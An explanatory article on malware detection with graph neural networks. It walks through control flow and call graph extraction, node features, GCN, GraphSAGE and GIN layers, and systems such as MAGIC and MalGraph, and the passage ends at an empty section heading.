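# Graph-based malware detection: control flow graphs, function call graphs and the problem of explaining the verdict

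## How a program becomes a control flow graph or a function call graph

Malware is software designed to damage a device or turn it against its owner. Malware detection means deciding whether a program is malicious or harmless. Family classification means assigning a malicious program to a group that shares code or behaviour, usually under a name coined by an antivirus company. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Android apps in graph form, gives the example of Emotet, a family of Trojan horses known for email spam and the theft of login details. The labels that researchers train on come from a vote among antivirus engines. Hossain and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least two of about 70 engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they used the family name with the most votes.

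Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, stored patterns that match a known malicious file. The crudest signature is a hash, a short code computed from all the bytes of a file, so changing one byte breaks the match. Looser signatures look for characteristic runs of bytes or instructions, but a trivial edit to the source code can make the compiler reorder instructions or use different registers (the processor's internal storage slots), which breaks these signatures too. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) cites an AV-Test Institute figure of more than 360,000 new samples a day, which is too many to write a new signature for every variant.

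Small edits of this kind have much less effect on a program's structure, meaning which pieces of code can follow which and which functions call which. That structure is a graph. A graph neural network (GNN), which takes a graph as input and updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, can learn to tell malicious graphs from harmless ones. However, it returns a verdict on thousands of nodes without indicating which code led to it. An explanation can only point to code that the graph contains, so whether anyone can explain the verdict depends first on what went into the graph.

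### A small program and its two graphs

A compiled program is a string of bytes. Disassembly recovers the processor's instructions from those bytes. *SoK* (Pang, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a study of disassembly tools, defines a perfect disassembly as one that also separates the code from any data mixed in with it. A basic block is a run of instructions that the processor enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. A control flow graph (CFG) is a directed graph whose nodes are basic blocks and whose edges are the possible transitions from one block to the next. Frances Allen introduced the idea in a 1970 paper on control flow analysis.

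An example program opens a file, combines each byte with a secret key using XOR, sends the result over the network and exits. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and yields a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same key twice restores the original, which makes XOR a simple way to scramble data.

| Block | Instructions in outline | Next block |
|---|---|---|
| B1 open | set counter to 0; load file name; call `open` | B2 |
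| B2 loop test | compare counter with file length; if equal, jump to B4 | B3 or B4 |
| B3 XOR body | load byte; XOR it with key; store byte; add 1 to counter; jump to B2 | B2 |
| B4 send | load address of the scrambled bytes; call `send` | B5 |
| B5 exit | load exit code; call `exit` | none |

B5 follows B4 with no branch between them, so a strict textbook construction might merge the two. They are separate here because extraction tools commonly end a block at a function call, where the processor jumps to other code.

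A computer stores the graph as an adjacency matrix *A*, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if control can pass from block *i* to block *j*, and 0 otherwise.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the row of B2 has two ones, so B2 is the only branch. The ones at (B2, B3) and (B3, B2) are the loop. Swapping the first two instructions of B1, or rewriting the test in B2 so that it jumps when the values differ, changes the file's bytes and any hash of the file but leaves the matrix the same. Something like this seems to happen in practice. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC DGG Dataset 2025* (2025), a collection of graphs from Windows programs, includes CFGs that have the same shape but come from different files.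 The institute guesses that malware authors altered the code to escape signatures and left the flow intact, or that the files belong to one family.

A backup tool that scrambles a document before uploading it could have the same five blocks and five edges. Whether a program is stealing the file or backing it up depends on whose file it is and who asked for the upload, and neither the graph nor its matrix records this. A classifier therefore has to rely on patterns that happen to be more common in one class than in the other.

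A function call graph (FCG) is a directed graph whose nodes are functions, with an edge from each function to every function it calls. The toy program has one function of its own, `main`, which contains all five blocks and calls three functions supplied by the system. Its FCG therefore has four nodes and three edges: `main` to `open`, `main` to `send` and `main` to `exit`. The FCG doesn't show the loop or the XOR. If the programmer had put the loop into a separate function called `scramble`, the graph would have a fifth node, but it still wouldn't show what happens inside that function. However, the FCG makes it easy to see that one function both opens files and uses the network, which may be hard to find among the thousands of blocks in a real program's CFG.

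Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023) describe the same trade-off in *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning*. The CFG covers the paths within functions, and the FCG covers the relations between them. Some systems they review use both, turning each function's CFG into numbers attached to that function's node in the FCG. Many malware papers also use "CFG" for one large graph of the whole program, in which call and return edges join the functions together. CFGs and FCGs are about equally common in the literature from 2015 to 2024 that Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues surveyed, accounting for 26% and 24.7% of the graph types in use. Graphs of calls to the operating system's programming interface are close behind.

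The choice of node also limits how detailed any later explanation can be. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, point out that individual instructions are not visible in the structure of a CFG. An explainer can single out B3, but it cannot show that the XOR mattered and the counter did not. With an FCG, the explanation is coarser still, because the smallest unit it can single out is the whole of `main`.

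### Static extraction

Static extraction builds the graph from the program's code without running it. This is fairly easy for Android apps. An app comes as an APK file, a compressed package that contains resources, a manifest listing the permissions the app requests, and the code in DEX format. A DEX file stores each method (function) as a separate named item, so a tool doesn't have to guess where one ends and the next begins.

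The usual tool is Androguard, an open-source Python program. It unpacks the APK, reads the DEX file, creates a node for each method and draws an edge for each call. According to its documentation, every edge records the position of the call inside the calling method, and two calls between the same pair of methods give two edges. Androguard also marks each node as internal (the app defines the method) or external (it does not). External methods are often functions of Android itself, but an external node may also be a method that the tool failed to find. In the documentation's example, a Trojan's internal methods lead to the external ones that write text messages.

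The process takes little enough computation to run on a huge scale. *A Large-Scale Database for Graph Representation Learning* (2020) reports that it took about a week on a 16-core machine for *MalNet*, a collection of more than a million Android call graphs. The collection keeps the graphs as extracted, including edge directions, disconnected components and methods with no calls.

Windows programs are harder to turn into graphs because their machine code carries no such list of methods. Tools decode it by either linear sweep or recursive descent. Linear sweep decodes the bytes in order from the start of a code region, including any data among them, so if the toy program stored its key between B3 and B4, the sweep would decode the key as instructions. Recursive descent starts at an address known to be code and follows the jumps and calls from there. It seldom mistakes data for code, but it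 misses any code it can't reach this way.

angr, an open-source Python library for analysing compiled programs, has a static extractor of the second kind called CFGFast. angr's *Control-flow Graph Recovery (CFG)*, a page of the library's documentation, sets out the procedure, and the toy program is small enough to follow it through. The extractor begins at the entry point, B1, and collects the block's exits. B1 ends in a call to a fixed address, so the extractor records a new function there, `open`, and adds a provisional edge to the block after the call, B2, on the assumption that `open` will return. B2 has two exits with fixed addresses, so B3 and B4 join the queue of blocks to analyse. B3 jumps back to B2, which gives an edge but no new block. B4 calls `send` and gets a provisional edge to B5. B5 calls `exit`, which never returns, and once the extractor has established this it removes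 the provisional edge to whatever bytes come after B5. Any exit without a fixed address goes to a separate routine that tries to work out where it might lead.

Pang and colleagues ran nine disassemblers, including angr, on 3,788 programs for Linux and Windows. Recursive descent alone missed 49.35% of the code on average. The tools use heuristics to recover more code. Searching the gaps for instructions that typically begin a function found 17.36% of all functions on average and raised code coverage by 31.55%. angr then sweeps the remaining gaps, which adds roughly another 8% but mistakes some data for code. The programs came from ordinary compilers and the study excluded obfuscated code, so malware is probably no easier to disassemble.

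### Emulating the program, or running it

Dynamic extraction builds the graph by running or emulating the program. Much of the work on explaining Windows malware uses the word "dynamic" for emulation. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, and later Higgins and colleagues, obtained their "dynamically generated" graphs from angr, which uses symbolic execution rather than recording malware as it runs in a sandbox. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) describes dynamic graphs as coming from monitoring a program's behaviour at run time, but its own were extracted by dynamic symbolic execution.

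Symbolic execution steps through the code with symbols in place of unknown values. In the toy program, the symbol *n* stands for the unknown length of the file. After B1 the counter is 0, and B2 tests whether 0 equals *n*. A constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can hold together, finds that both answers are possible. The emulator therefore follows both branches without needing a real file, and records an edge from B2 to B4 for an empty file and from B2 to B3 for any other.

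Solving branch conditions helps with obfuscated code. Suppose a malware author adds a jump to a block of junk code that runs only if twice some whole number is odd. A static extractor that doesn't check whether the condition can be true adds an edge to the junk block. A solver can prove that the condition is never true, so the edge is removed.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, which published the angr graphs as a dataset, describes emulated CFGs as smaller, better connected and less noisy than static ones, and so more suitable for GNNs. The developers of angr are less positive. They describe the emulated graph as more accurate in theory but dramatically slower to produce and typically less complete, because the emulator handles system calls and some hardware features imperfectly. They advise users in doubt to try the static extractor first. A graph may therefore be small because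 the emulator discarded impossible paths or because it failed to reach relevant code. Some samples also exhausted the computer's memory, and the institute keeps these apart from the main dataset, which is therefore skewed towards programs the emulator can handle.

Emulation can also put several copies of the same block in the graph. A function returns to whichever piece of code called it, so the same block can lead to different places on different occasions. At its default setting for emulated graphs, angr therefore analyses a function once for each direct caller, and a block inside a much-used function can appear as many separate nodes. With a single shared copy, the graph would contain paths that no run can take, which enter the function from one caller and return to another. Tracking longer chains of callers removes more of these false paths, but the analysis time grows exponentially.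 Because of the copies, an explainer may rate the same code as important in one place and irrelevant in another.

Running a program reveals calls that certainly happen, but only a few of them. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, inserted a logging statement at the start of every method and at every call in 1,000 recent Android apps, then ran each app for five minutes while a tool pressed buttons at random. The runs reached 8% of an app's methods on average (median 4%). Malware that waits for a particular date or command would stay inactive during such a test.

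### Why the graph is always approximate

Murphy, Notkin and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Static Call Graph Extractors*, define the ideal static call graph as the one that contains exactly those calls that occur in some possible execution. They note that computing it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however well engineered, can do it for every program. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer in general. For any program *P*, we can write a new program whose `main` first runs *P* and then calls a function *f* that appears nowhere else. The exact call graph contains an edge from `main` to *f* if and only if *P* finishes, so a tool that always drew the exact graph would solve the halting problem.

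Every extractor must include some calls that never happen or omit some that do. Connecting every function to every other would avoid omissions, but the graph would be useless. Murphy and colleagues ran nine extractors on the source code of three C programs, including the GNU C compiler, and got considerably different graphs for the same program, partly because the tools treated macros and function pointers differently.

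Function pointers are an example of a broader problem, indirect control flow, in which the program computes the destination of a jump or call while it runs. If the toy program looked up the address of `send` at run time and called the function through that address, the FCG could be missing the edge from `main` to `send`, which is the most suspicious thing about the program. angr marks functions that contain a jump or call it could not resolve, but people who build datasets don't have to pass that mark on to the classifier.

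Android apps have a similar problem because Android itself calls some of their methods. When an app calls `execute` on a background task it has defined, Android starts the method `doInBackground`, although no instruction in the app calls it. Samhi and colleagues compared the methods that ran in their tests with the call graphs of 13 static tools. On average, the tools missed 61% of those methods, and even in the best case they missed at least 40%. Tools with more precise call graphs tended to miss more. The team also tried the tools on Scylla, Android malware that hides its harmful code behind a system scheduler, and only four of the 13 could reach the trigger.

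Androguard was not among the 13, so the 61% does not apply to the call graphs in most Android datasets. Androguard lists every method it finds in the DEX file, reachable or not, so a method like `doInBackground` should still appear as a node, missing only its incoming edge. These missing edges probably account for some of the many small disconnected pieces in the *MalNet* graphs. A GNN still processes the code in such a piece, but no information can pass between that piece and the part of the app that triggers it.

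Packing is the most drastic obstacle. A packed program contains its real code in compressed or encrypted form, plus a small loader that restores the code in memory and jumps to it. Mitra, Torri and Mittal (2023), in *Survey of Malware Analysis through Control Flow Graph using Machine Learning*, note that the CFG at run time then differs from the one in the file. If the toy program were packed, a static extractor would find the loader, quite possibly a loop that XORs bytes with a key, but none of B1 to B5. Harmless software uses packers too, so a classifier that learns to recognise loaders is detecting packing rather than malice. The remedy is to extract the graph after the program has unpacked itself. One system in their survey runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and then removes the unpacking code from the graph. It can separate the two because the unpacking functions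 and the malware's own functions do not call each other.

Other obfuscation leaves the code in place but distorts the graph by adding junk blocks or false branches, or by loading some code only later. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2025) cites these gaps in static CFGs as its reason for preferring dynamic ones. Based on the coverage figures above, dynamic extraction avoids these gaps but leaves others.

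### What each node carries

A bare graph records only which node leads to which. Before a GNN can use it, each node needs a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. The simplest method counts the node's instructions by type. If the counts are listed in the order data moves, arithmetic and logic, comparisons, calls, and jumps, the XOR body B3 becomes (2, 2, 0, 0, 1) and the loop test B2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). B4 and B5 both become (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), even though one sends stolen data and the other exits the program, so only their positions in the graph distinguish them.

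A more detailed method encodes the instructions themselves. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues split each instruction of a Windows program into seven components and encode them as 438 numbers: 256 for the opcode (the part that names the operation), 9 for prefixes, 20 each for two bytes that specify registers and memory addressing, 64 for an address offset, 64 for a constant, and 5 that record which optional components are present. The XOR in B3 puts a 1 in one of the 256 opcode places, and if the key is a constant in the code, its bits fill the 64 places for the constant. The encoding of the call in B4 includes an address but not the name `send`.

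The next step pools the vectors of a block's instructions into one vector for the whole block. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues allow an average, a maximum or a learned weighting, while Higgins and colleagues use a plain sum. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the length of the block, but both discard the order of the instructions. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a vector into fewer numbers and rebuild it from them, then reduces the 438 numbers to 64. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and ignores whether a program is malicious, so it may discard a rare detail that would identify the program as malware.

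A third approach uses methods from language processing. Hybroid, an Android detector that Bilot and colleagues describe, learns a vector for each opcode by predicting the opcodes around it, as word2vec does with words, and represents a block by the weighted mean of its opcode vectors. It ignores the operands, the values the opcodes act on. MCBG, a classifier in the survey by Mitra and colleagues, trains the language model BERT to fill in hidden parts of instructions and to predict which block comes next.

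Researchers have tried describing each node of an FCG by the number of text strings or jumps in the function, the permissions it needs or a learned summary of its opcodes. Others use only the node's position in the graph. *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lists several measures of position, from a node's number of connections to PageRank, the score Google devised for web pages. One detector in the survey by Bilot and colleagues uses only the number of functions that each function calls.

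Function names are the features that a human reader would miss most. A malware author can rename `main` or `scramble`, but a direct call to a system function such as `send` has to use the system's name for it. *MalNet* nevertheless omits all names from its published graphs, to avoid helping people who might reverse engineer the malware. A neural network can still classify such a graph, but an analyst who is given node 4112 as the reason for the verdict has nothing to look up. Hossain and colleagues published their graphs in two versions, one with method names and one with numbers, along with a key that maps each number to its name.

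## How a graph neural network classifies a program

A GNN takes a graph with a feature vector on every node and classifies it in three stages. First, it updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours. The result is an embedding for each node, a list of numbers that represents it. Second, a step called the readout combines the node embeddings into one embedding for the whole graph. Third, an ordinary classifier produces a verdict from the graph embedding alone. An explanation therefore has to trace the verdict back through the readout and the node updates, which both mix information from different pieces of code.

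### Message passing

One round of updating is called message passing. Shokouhinejad and colleagues give the general rule:

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{h_j^{(l-1)} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the embedding of node $i$ after round $l$, $h_i^{(0)}$ is its initial feature vector, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGG condenses the neighbours' embeddings into a single vector, and UPDATE combines that vector with the node's own embedding. Each round is one layer of the network. All nodes update simultaneously by the same rule, so a trained network can process a graph of five blocks or five thousand.

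To illustrate a round, each block in the toy program can carry a single number, its count of arithmetic instructions. To make the signal stronger, B3 now scrambles two bytes per pass, so it contains two XORs and two additions. The comparison in B2 also counts as arithmetic, because a processor compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other. The blocks therefore start at 0, 1, 4, 0 and 0. The simplest update replaces each block's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values, ignoring the direction of the edges. B2 has three neighbours (B1, B3 and B4), so its new value is (1 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.25.

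| Block | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 open | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| B2 loop test | 1 | 1.25 | 1.146 |
| B3 XOR body | 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| B4 send | 0 | 0.33 | 0.528 |
| B5 exit | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

After one round, B1's value comes entirely from B2. B3 is two steps away from B1, but it raised B2's value in the first round, and the second round passes part of that increase to B1. Of B1's final 0.875, 0.5 comes from B3 and 0.375 from B2. In general, after *k* rounds a node carries information from up to *k* steps away. B5 is three steps from B3, so B3 has not affected its value after two rounds.

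B1 contains no arithmetic, but after two rounds it has the third-highest value in the graph, and most of that value comes from another block. An explainer that scored blocks by their final embeddings could easily point to B1 when the code that matters is in B3.

### The graph convolutional network

The most common GNN in this field is probably the graph convolutional network (GCN). Higgins and colleagues trained 18 of them for their 2026 study. Its update rule is close to the averaging above, with learned weights added:

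$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)}\left[\frac{h_i^{(l-1)}}{d_i} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \frac{h_j^{(l-1)}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\right]\right)$$

The first term in the square brackets is the node's own share, and the sum adds the shares of its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the network learns in training. Each layer has its own matrix and applies it to every node. The matrix combines the numbers in an embedding, so one of the new numbers might be high for blocks with a lot of arithmetic and few calls. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

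The degree $d_i$ is the number of connections node $i$ has, including one to itself. In the toy graph the degrees are 2, 4, 2, 3 and 2. If we set the weight to 1, one round gives 0.35, 1.66, 2.35, 0.29 and 0. B2 ends up higher than it did with plain averaging because B3's 4 is now multiplied by $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2}$, about 0.35, instead of 0.25. Plain averaging uses only the receiving node's degree. The GCN also uses the sender's, so the more connections a node has, the less of its value it passes to each neighbour. A logging routine that a thousand functions call therefore has little influence on any one of them.

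Bilot and colleagues write the same rule for the whole graph at once:

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l-1)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H$ is one node's embedding. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and the identity matrix $I$ adds a connection from each node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees.

More layers let information travel further, but they also make the nodes more alike. In the toy graph, the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks from 4 to 2.5 to 1.7. If the averaging went on forever, every block would approach 12/13, or about 0.92, and the XOR loop would be indistinguishable from the exit. This problem, called over-smoothing, is one reason these networks are shallow. Shokouhinejad and colleagues used three layers, so each block's representation includes information only from code up to three steps away, a small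 neighbourhood in a graph of thousands of blocks. Only the readout combines information from distant parts of the program.

The GCN reached an accuracy of 94.74%. However, the dataset contained 2,146 malicious programs and 510 harmless ones, so a detector that labeled every program malicious would be right about 81% of the time.

### GraphSAGE, GIN and attention

Other GNNs differ from the GCN mainly in how they combine a node with its neighbours. GraphSAGE averages the neighbours, places the result next to the node's own embedding and applies the learned weights to both. For B3 it would pass on the pair (4, 1), whereas the averaging rule gives 2.5, which doesn't show how much of the arithmetic is in B3 and how much is in its neighbours. On large graphs GraphSAGE also samples a fixed number of neighbours for each node, which limits the computation for a function with thousands of callers.

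In each layer, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' embeddings and passes the total through a small neural network. Unlike averaging, adding preserves information about how many neighbours share a value. For example, a block with one neighbour of value 4 and a block with two such neighbours have the same average, 4, but different sums, 4 and 8.

A graph attention network learns how much each neighbour should count. It computes a score for every connected pair of nodes from their embeddings, then rescales the scores so that the weights of each node's neighbours add up to 1. For B2, the network might learn to give B3 most of the weight and B1 and B4 very little. Bilot and colleagues describe one system that applies attention to call graphs, with F1 scores of 90.88% and 72.44% on two private datasets. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of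 malware that the detector catches.) Attention weights may not explain the verdict, even though they look as if they do.

It isn't clear that the choice among these layers matters much. In *A Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Malhotra, Potika and Stamp (2023) trained nine GNNs on *MalNet-Tiny*, a subset of *MalNet* with 5,000 call graphs in five equal classes. They described each function with only five numbers: its count of connections, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbours' counts. They also tried three of the networks with "jumping knowledge", a remedy for over-smoothing that feeds the embeddings from every layer, instead of only the last, into the readout.

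| Network | Accuracy | With jumping knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| GIN | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 79.1% | 92.9% |

An ordinary neural network without message passing reached 80.5% on the same features, so most of the GNNs benefited considerably from the graph. But a single design choice changes the ranking of the three layers, and the supposed remedy made the GCN worse. An earlier study on the same dataset, which Bilot and colleagues review, gave all three networks jumping knowledge and found GraphSAGE clearly the best. Such differences probably depend as much on tuning as on the layers themselves.

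### What is lost without edge direction

The toy calculation left out the direction of the edges, as do some published networks. The GCN formula comes from mathematics that assumes a symmetric adjacency matrix, in which every edge runs both ways. Shokouhinejad and colleagues note that networks of this type handle directed graphs poorly.

Making the toy program's matrix symmetric erases the loop between B2 and B3, because a single edge from B2 to B3 would produce the same symmetric matrix as an edge in each direction. A program that scrambles two bytes and stops would therefore have the same graph as one that works through a whole file. In a call graph, a symmetric matrix doesn't distinguish calling from being called. A function that calls twenty others and a function with twenty callers both become nodes with twenty neighbours, although the first may be the part of a Trojan that carries out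 its operator's commands and the second is more likely a harmless utility.

Respecting direction also has a drawback. If information moves only along the edges, B1 receives none, because no edge leads to it, so its embedding cannot reflect what the program does next. A network can avoid this by learning separate weights for incoming and outgoing edges. SDGNet, a detector in the survey by Bilot and colleagues, instead converts each directed graph of calls to the operating system's programming interface into three symmetric matrices, processes each one and merges the results.

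### From node embeddings to a verdict

The classifier needs an input of fixed length, but programs have different numbers of blocks. The readout therefore combines all the node embeddings into one vector of fixed length. The simplest readouts take the sum, mean or maximum of each entry of the embeddings across the nodes. After two rounds, the toy program's node embeddings have a sum of 4.59, a mean of 0.92 and a maximum of 1.88.

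Program size affects the sum, mean and maximum differently. Suppose the five blocks belong to a program with 995 other blocks that contain no arithmetic and have no edges to these five. The sum and the maximum stay the same, but the mean falls to 0.005 and barely reflects the loop. If the other blocks each contained a little ordinary arithmetic, they would make up most of the sum too, and only the maximum would still reflect the loop. But the maximum is the same whether a program has one such loop or fifty. An attention readout is a compromise that takes a weighted mean, and the network learns which nodes to weight more heavily.

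Sort pooling keeps several nodes separate instead of combining them all. Zhang, Cui and colleagues introduced it in *An End-to-End Deep Learning Architecture for Graph Classification* (2018) because they thought summing discards too much information about individual nodes. Their network, DGCNN, uses the averaging rule from the toy calculation, with learned weights and a non-linear function added. It then gives each node a row containing its embeddings from every layer and sorts the rows in descending order by the last number in the last layer. If two nodes tie, it compares the number before that, and so on. It keeps the first *k* rows, or adds rows of zeros if the graph has fewer than *k* nodes.

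With *k* = 3, the toy program becomes a table with the rows (2.5, 1.875) for B3, (1.25, 1.146) for B2 and (0.5, 0.875) for B1. The order depends on the nodes' features and surroundings rather than the blocks' positions in the file, so nodes with similar roles in different programs should end up in similar positions. A conventional convolutional network, like those used for images, can then process the table from top to bottom. However, sort pooling discards everything below row *k*, which here includes B4, the block that sends the data out. A trained network would have learned a more useful way to rank the blocks than the arithmetic in this example.

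The last stage is a standard classifier. It multiplies the graph's embedding $h_G$ by a weight matrix $W_c$, adds a vector of offsets $b_c$ and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c h_G + b_c)$$

In a two-class example, the maximum readout of 1.875, an invented weight of 2 and an invented offset of −3 give a score of 2 × 1.875 − 3 = 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 that the program is malicious. The usual training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is 0.39 if the program is malicious and 1.14 if it is harmless. Training adjusts all the weights, from the classifier back to the first layer, to reduce the average penalty over thousands of programs.

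Each training label applies to a whole file. The labels don't mark which blocks are malicious, so any pattern that separates the two classes will reduce the training loss.

### MAGIC: sorting the blocks of a control flow graph

The first systems of this kind date from about 2018. Zhu, Li and Niu (2018), in *Android Malware Detection using Large-scale Network Representation Learning*, applied a GCN to the call graphs of Android apps and believed they were the first to use graph representation learning for malware detection. Because graphs, unlike images, can't be resized to a common shape, they devised a way to train on batches of graphs of different sizes. To make up for the missing calls from Android itself, they added an artificial node, `dummyMain`, with an edge to every method. This puts any two methods within two steps of each other, although the GCN's normalisation makes the signal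 through a node with so many edges very weak.

*Classifying Malware Represented as Control Flow Graphs* (Yan, Yan and Jin, 2019) applied the approach to the CFGs of Windows malware with a system called MAGIC. Earlier systems either used features that experts designed by hand or compared graphs directly, which is slow. MAGIC disassembles a program, builds its CFG, describes each block with a short list of numbers and then applies a modified DGCNN. According to Bilot and colleagues, the team replaced the convolution after sort pooling with a layer of their own design and also used adaptive max pooling. Adaptive max pooling divides a table of any height into a fixed number of bands and keeps the highest values in each, so it also produces an output of constant size.

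Yan, Yan and Jin tested MAGIC on two datasets with more than 20,000 malware samples in total. They claimed only that it performed comparably to the best methods based on handcrafted features. Bilot and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.25% on the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge dataset, a public collection of Windows malware sorted into families, while Malhotra and colleagues list 99.42%. Scores on malware benchmarks are often inflated, so the difference between the two figures hardly matters.

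*A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) independently tested MAGIC and eight other methods on four datasets under the same conditions. Some of the others treated the program as an image or a sequence of bytes. No type of method clearly outperformed the rest, and the best results across the datasets came from a simple network that used raw bytes and no graph. In this comparison, the structure in a CFG didn't clearly improve accuracy, though it may be more meaningful to an analyst than a string of bytes.

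### MalGraph: a graph inside each node

MAGIC works on blocks and does not use the names of the system functions they call. *MalGraph* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines the two kinds of graph in a hierarchy, so that each function's CFG supplies the features of its node in the FCG.

In the toy program, MalGraph describes each of the five blocks of `main` by 11 counts, including calls, arithmetic instructions, comparisons and constants. Two layers of a simplified GraphSAGE update the blocks, and a maximum readout reduces them to one vector of 200 numbers for `main`. The functions `open`, `send` and `exit` are external, so MalGraph looks up their names in a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent external functions and converts each name into a vector of the same length. Two more GraphSAGE layers then pass information over the FCG. After the first, the embedding of `main` can reflect both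 its XOR loop and its calls to `open` and `send`. A second maximum readout and a small classifier produce the probability that the program is malicious.

Ling and colleagues took the malicious files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, and kept those that at least two thirds of the engines flagged. For harmless files, they installed about 3,000 popular software packages on a clean copy of Windows 10 and collected the programs. They unpacked packed files and dropped any file that was over 2 megabytes, had more than 3,000 functions in its call graph or had more than 10,000 blocks. The limits on graph size alone removed almost a fifth of the remaining files, so the results provide little evidence about large programs, which are also the hardest to explain. That left 106,551 malicious and 76,477 harmless programs. The team trained the model on malware collected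 before 6 May 2020 and tested it on later samples, but split the harmless programs at random.

An antivirus product must raise few false alarms, so Ling and colleagues measured how much malware each detector caught when it flagged only 1% or 0.1% of harmless files. They compared MalGraph with MAGIC and with EMBER, a model that uses more than 2,000 handcrafted features and no neural network. They also tested MalGraph with only one level of its hierarchy.

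| Detector | Malware caught at 1% false alarms | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 99.35% | 83.53% |
| MAGIC | 90.81% | not available |
| MalGraph, call graph only | 87.40% | 60.28% |
| MalGraph, CFGs only | 94.77% | 58.78% |
| MalGraph, full | 99.46% | 96.45% |

At 1% false alarms, MalGraph barely beats the handcrafted features. Its advantage appears at 0.1%, where the two levels together do much better than either alone. But the test set contained 9,943 harmless files, so 0.1% is about ten files, and the figures in the last column depend on how those ten happen to score. No threshold gave MAGIC a false alarm rate of exactly 0.1%, probably because too many harmless files shared its highest scores, so it has no entry there. The hierarchy evidently mattered more than the type of layer, since replacing GraphSAGE with a GCN raised the full model's first figure slightly,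 to 99.71%, and lowered the second to 92.09%.

Ling and colleagues also argued that the hierarchy makes evasion harder, because an attacker cannot easily change a program's structure without affecting what it does. But researchers have since evaded graph-based detectors.

The hierarchy lets an explainer identify `send` by name, but the model combines all the blocks of `main` into a single vector before information moves between functions. After finding that `main` was important, the explainer therefore needs a second explanation within the first to show that B3 was important.

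### Adding what the program does when it runs

Both systems are several years old, but their components are still in use. *AI-Based Malware Detection and Classification Algorithms* (2026) merges the CFG and the FCG into one graph with several types of node, then applies a GCN, attention and a pooling layer.

*Learning Joint Embeddings of Function and Process Call Graphs for Malware Detection* (Aneja, Aneja and Kantarcioglu, 2025) presents GeminiNet, which combines a program's function call graph with a process graph. The nodes of the process graph are the processes the program starts, and the edges show which process created or communicated with which. The team extracted function call graphs from 635 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and built the process graphs from logs of each program running for 60 seconds in a sandbox. The function call graphs average about 700 nodes and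 the process graphs fewer than five.

Each node has six features. Five are the connection statistics that Malhotra and colleagues used, and the sixth is the entropy of the whole file, a measure of how random its bytes look. Two separate GNNs turn the call graph and the process graph into embeddings $g_1$ and $g_2$, and GeminiNet combines them as a weighted sum:

$$g = \alpha_1 g_1 + \alpha_2 g_2, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$$

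The network learns the two weights during training. In five-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests on five different splits of the data, the best versions reached a mean F1 score of 0.85. The best model with only the call graph scored 0.72, and the best with only the process graph scored 0.83. Merging the two graphs into one gave 0.73.

Most of the performance therefore came from the tiny process graphs. Adding 700 functions raised the score by 0.02, while scores varied by 0.06 to 0.09 between splits. The combination did better in a comparison of the 100 best runs of each type, with a median of about 0.87 against 0.82, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 635 programs. The team had also put the call graphs at a disadvantage by replacing the function names with numbers.

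Aneja and colleagues suggest that the weights let the model favour the more informative graph for each program. In their formula, however, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are fixed after training and are the same for every program, so they cannot be used to tell whether a particular verdict came from the code or from its behaviour. The entropy feature also makes verdicts hard to explain, because every node carries the same whole-file value. If that value decides the verdict, an explainer that ranks nodes will still single out some of them, even though the evidence isn't located in any particular function.

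## What theory says about explaining verdicts on large graphs

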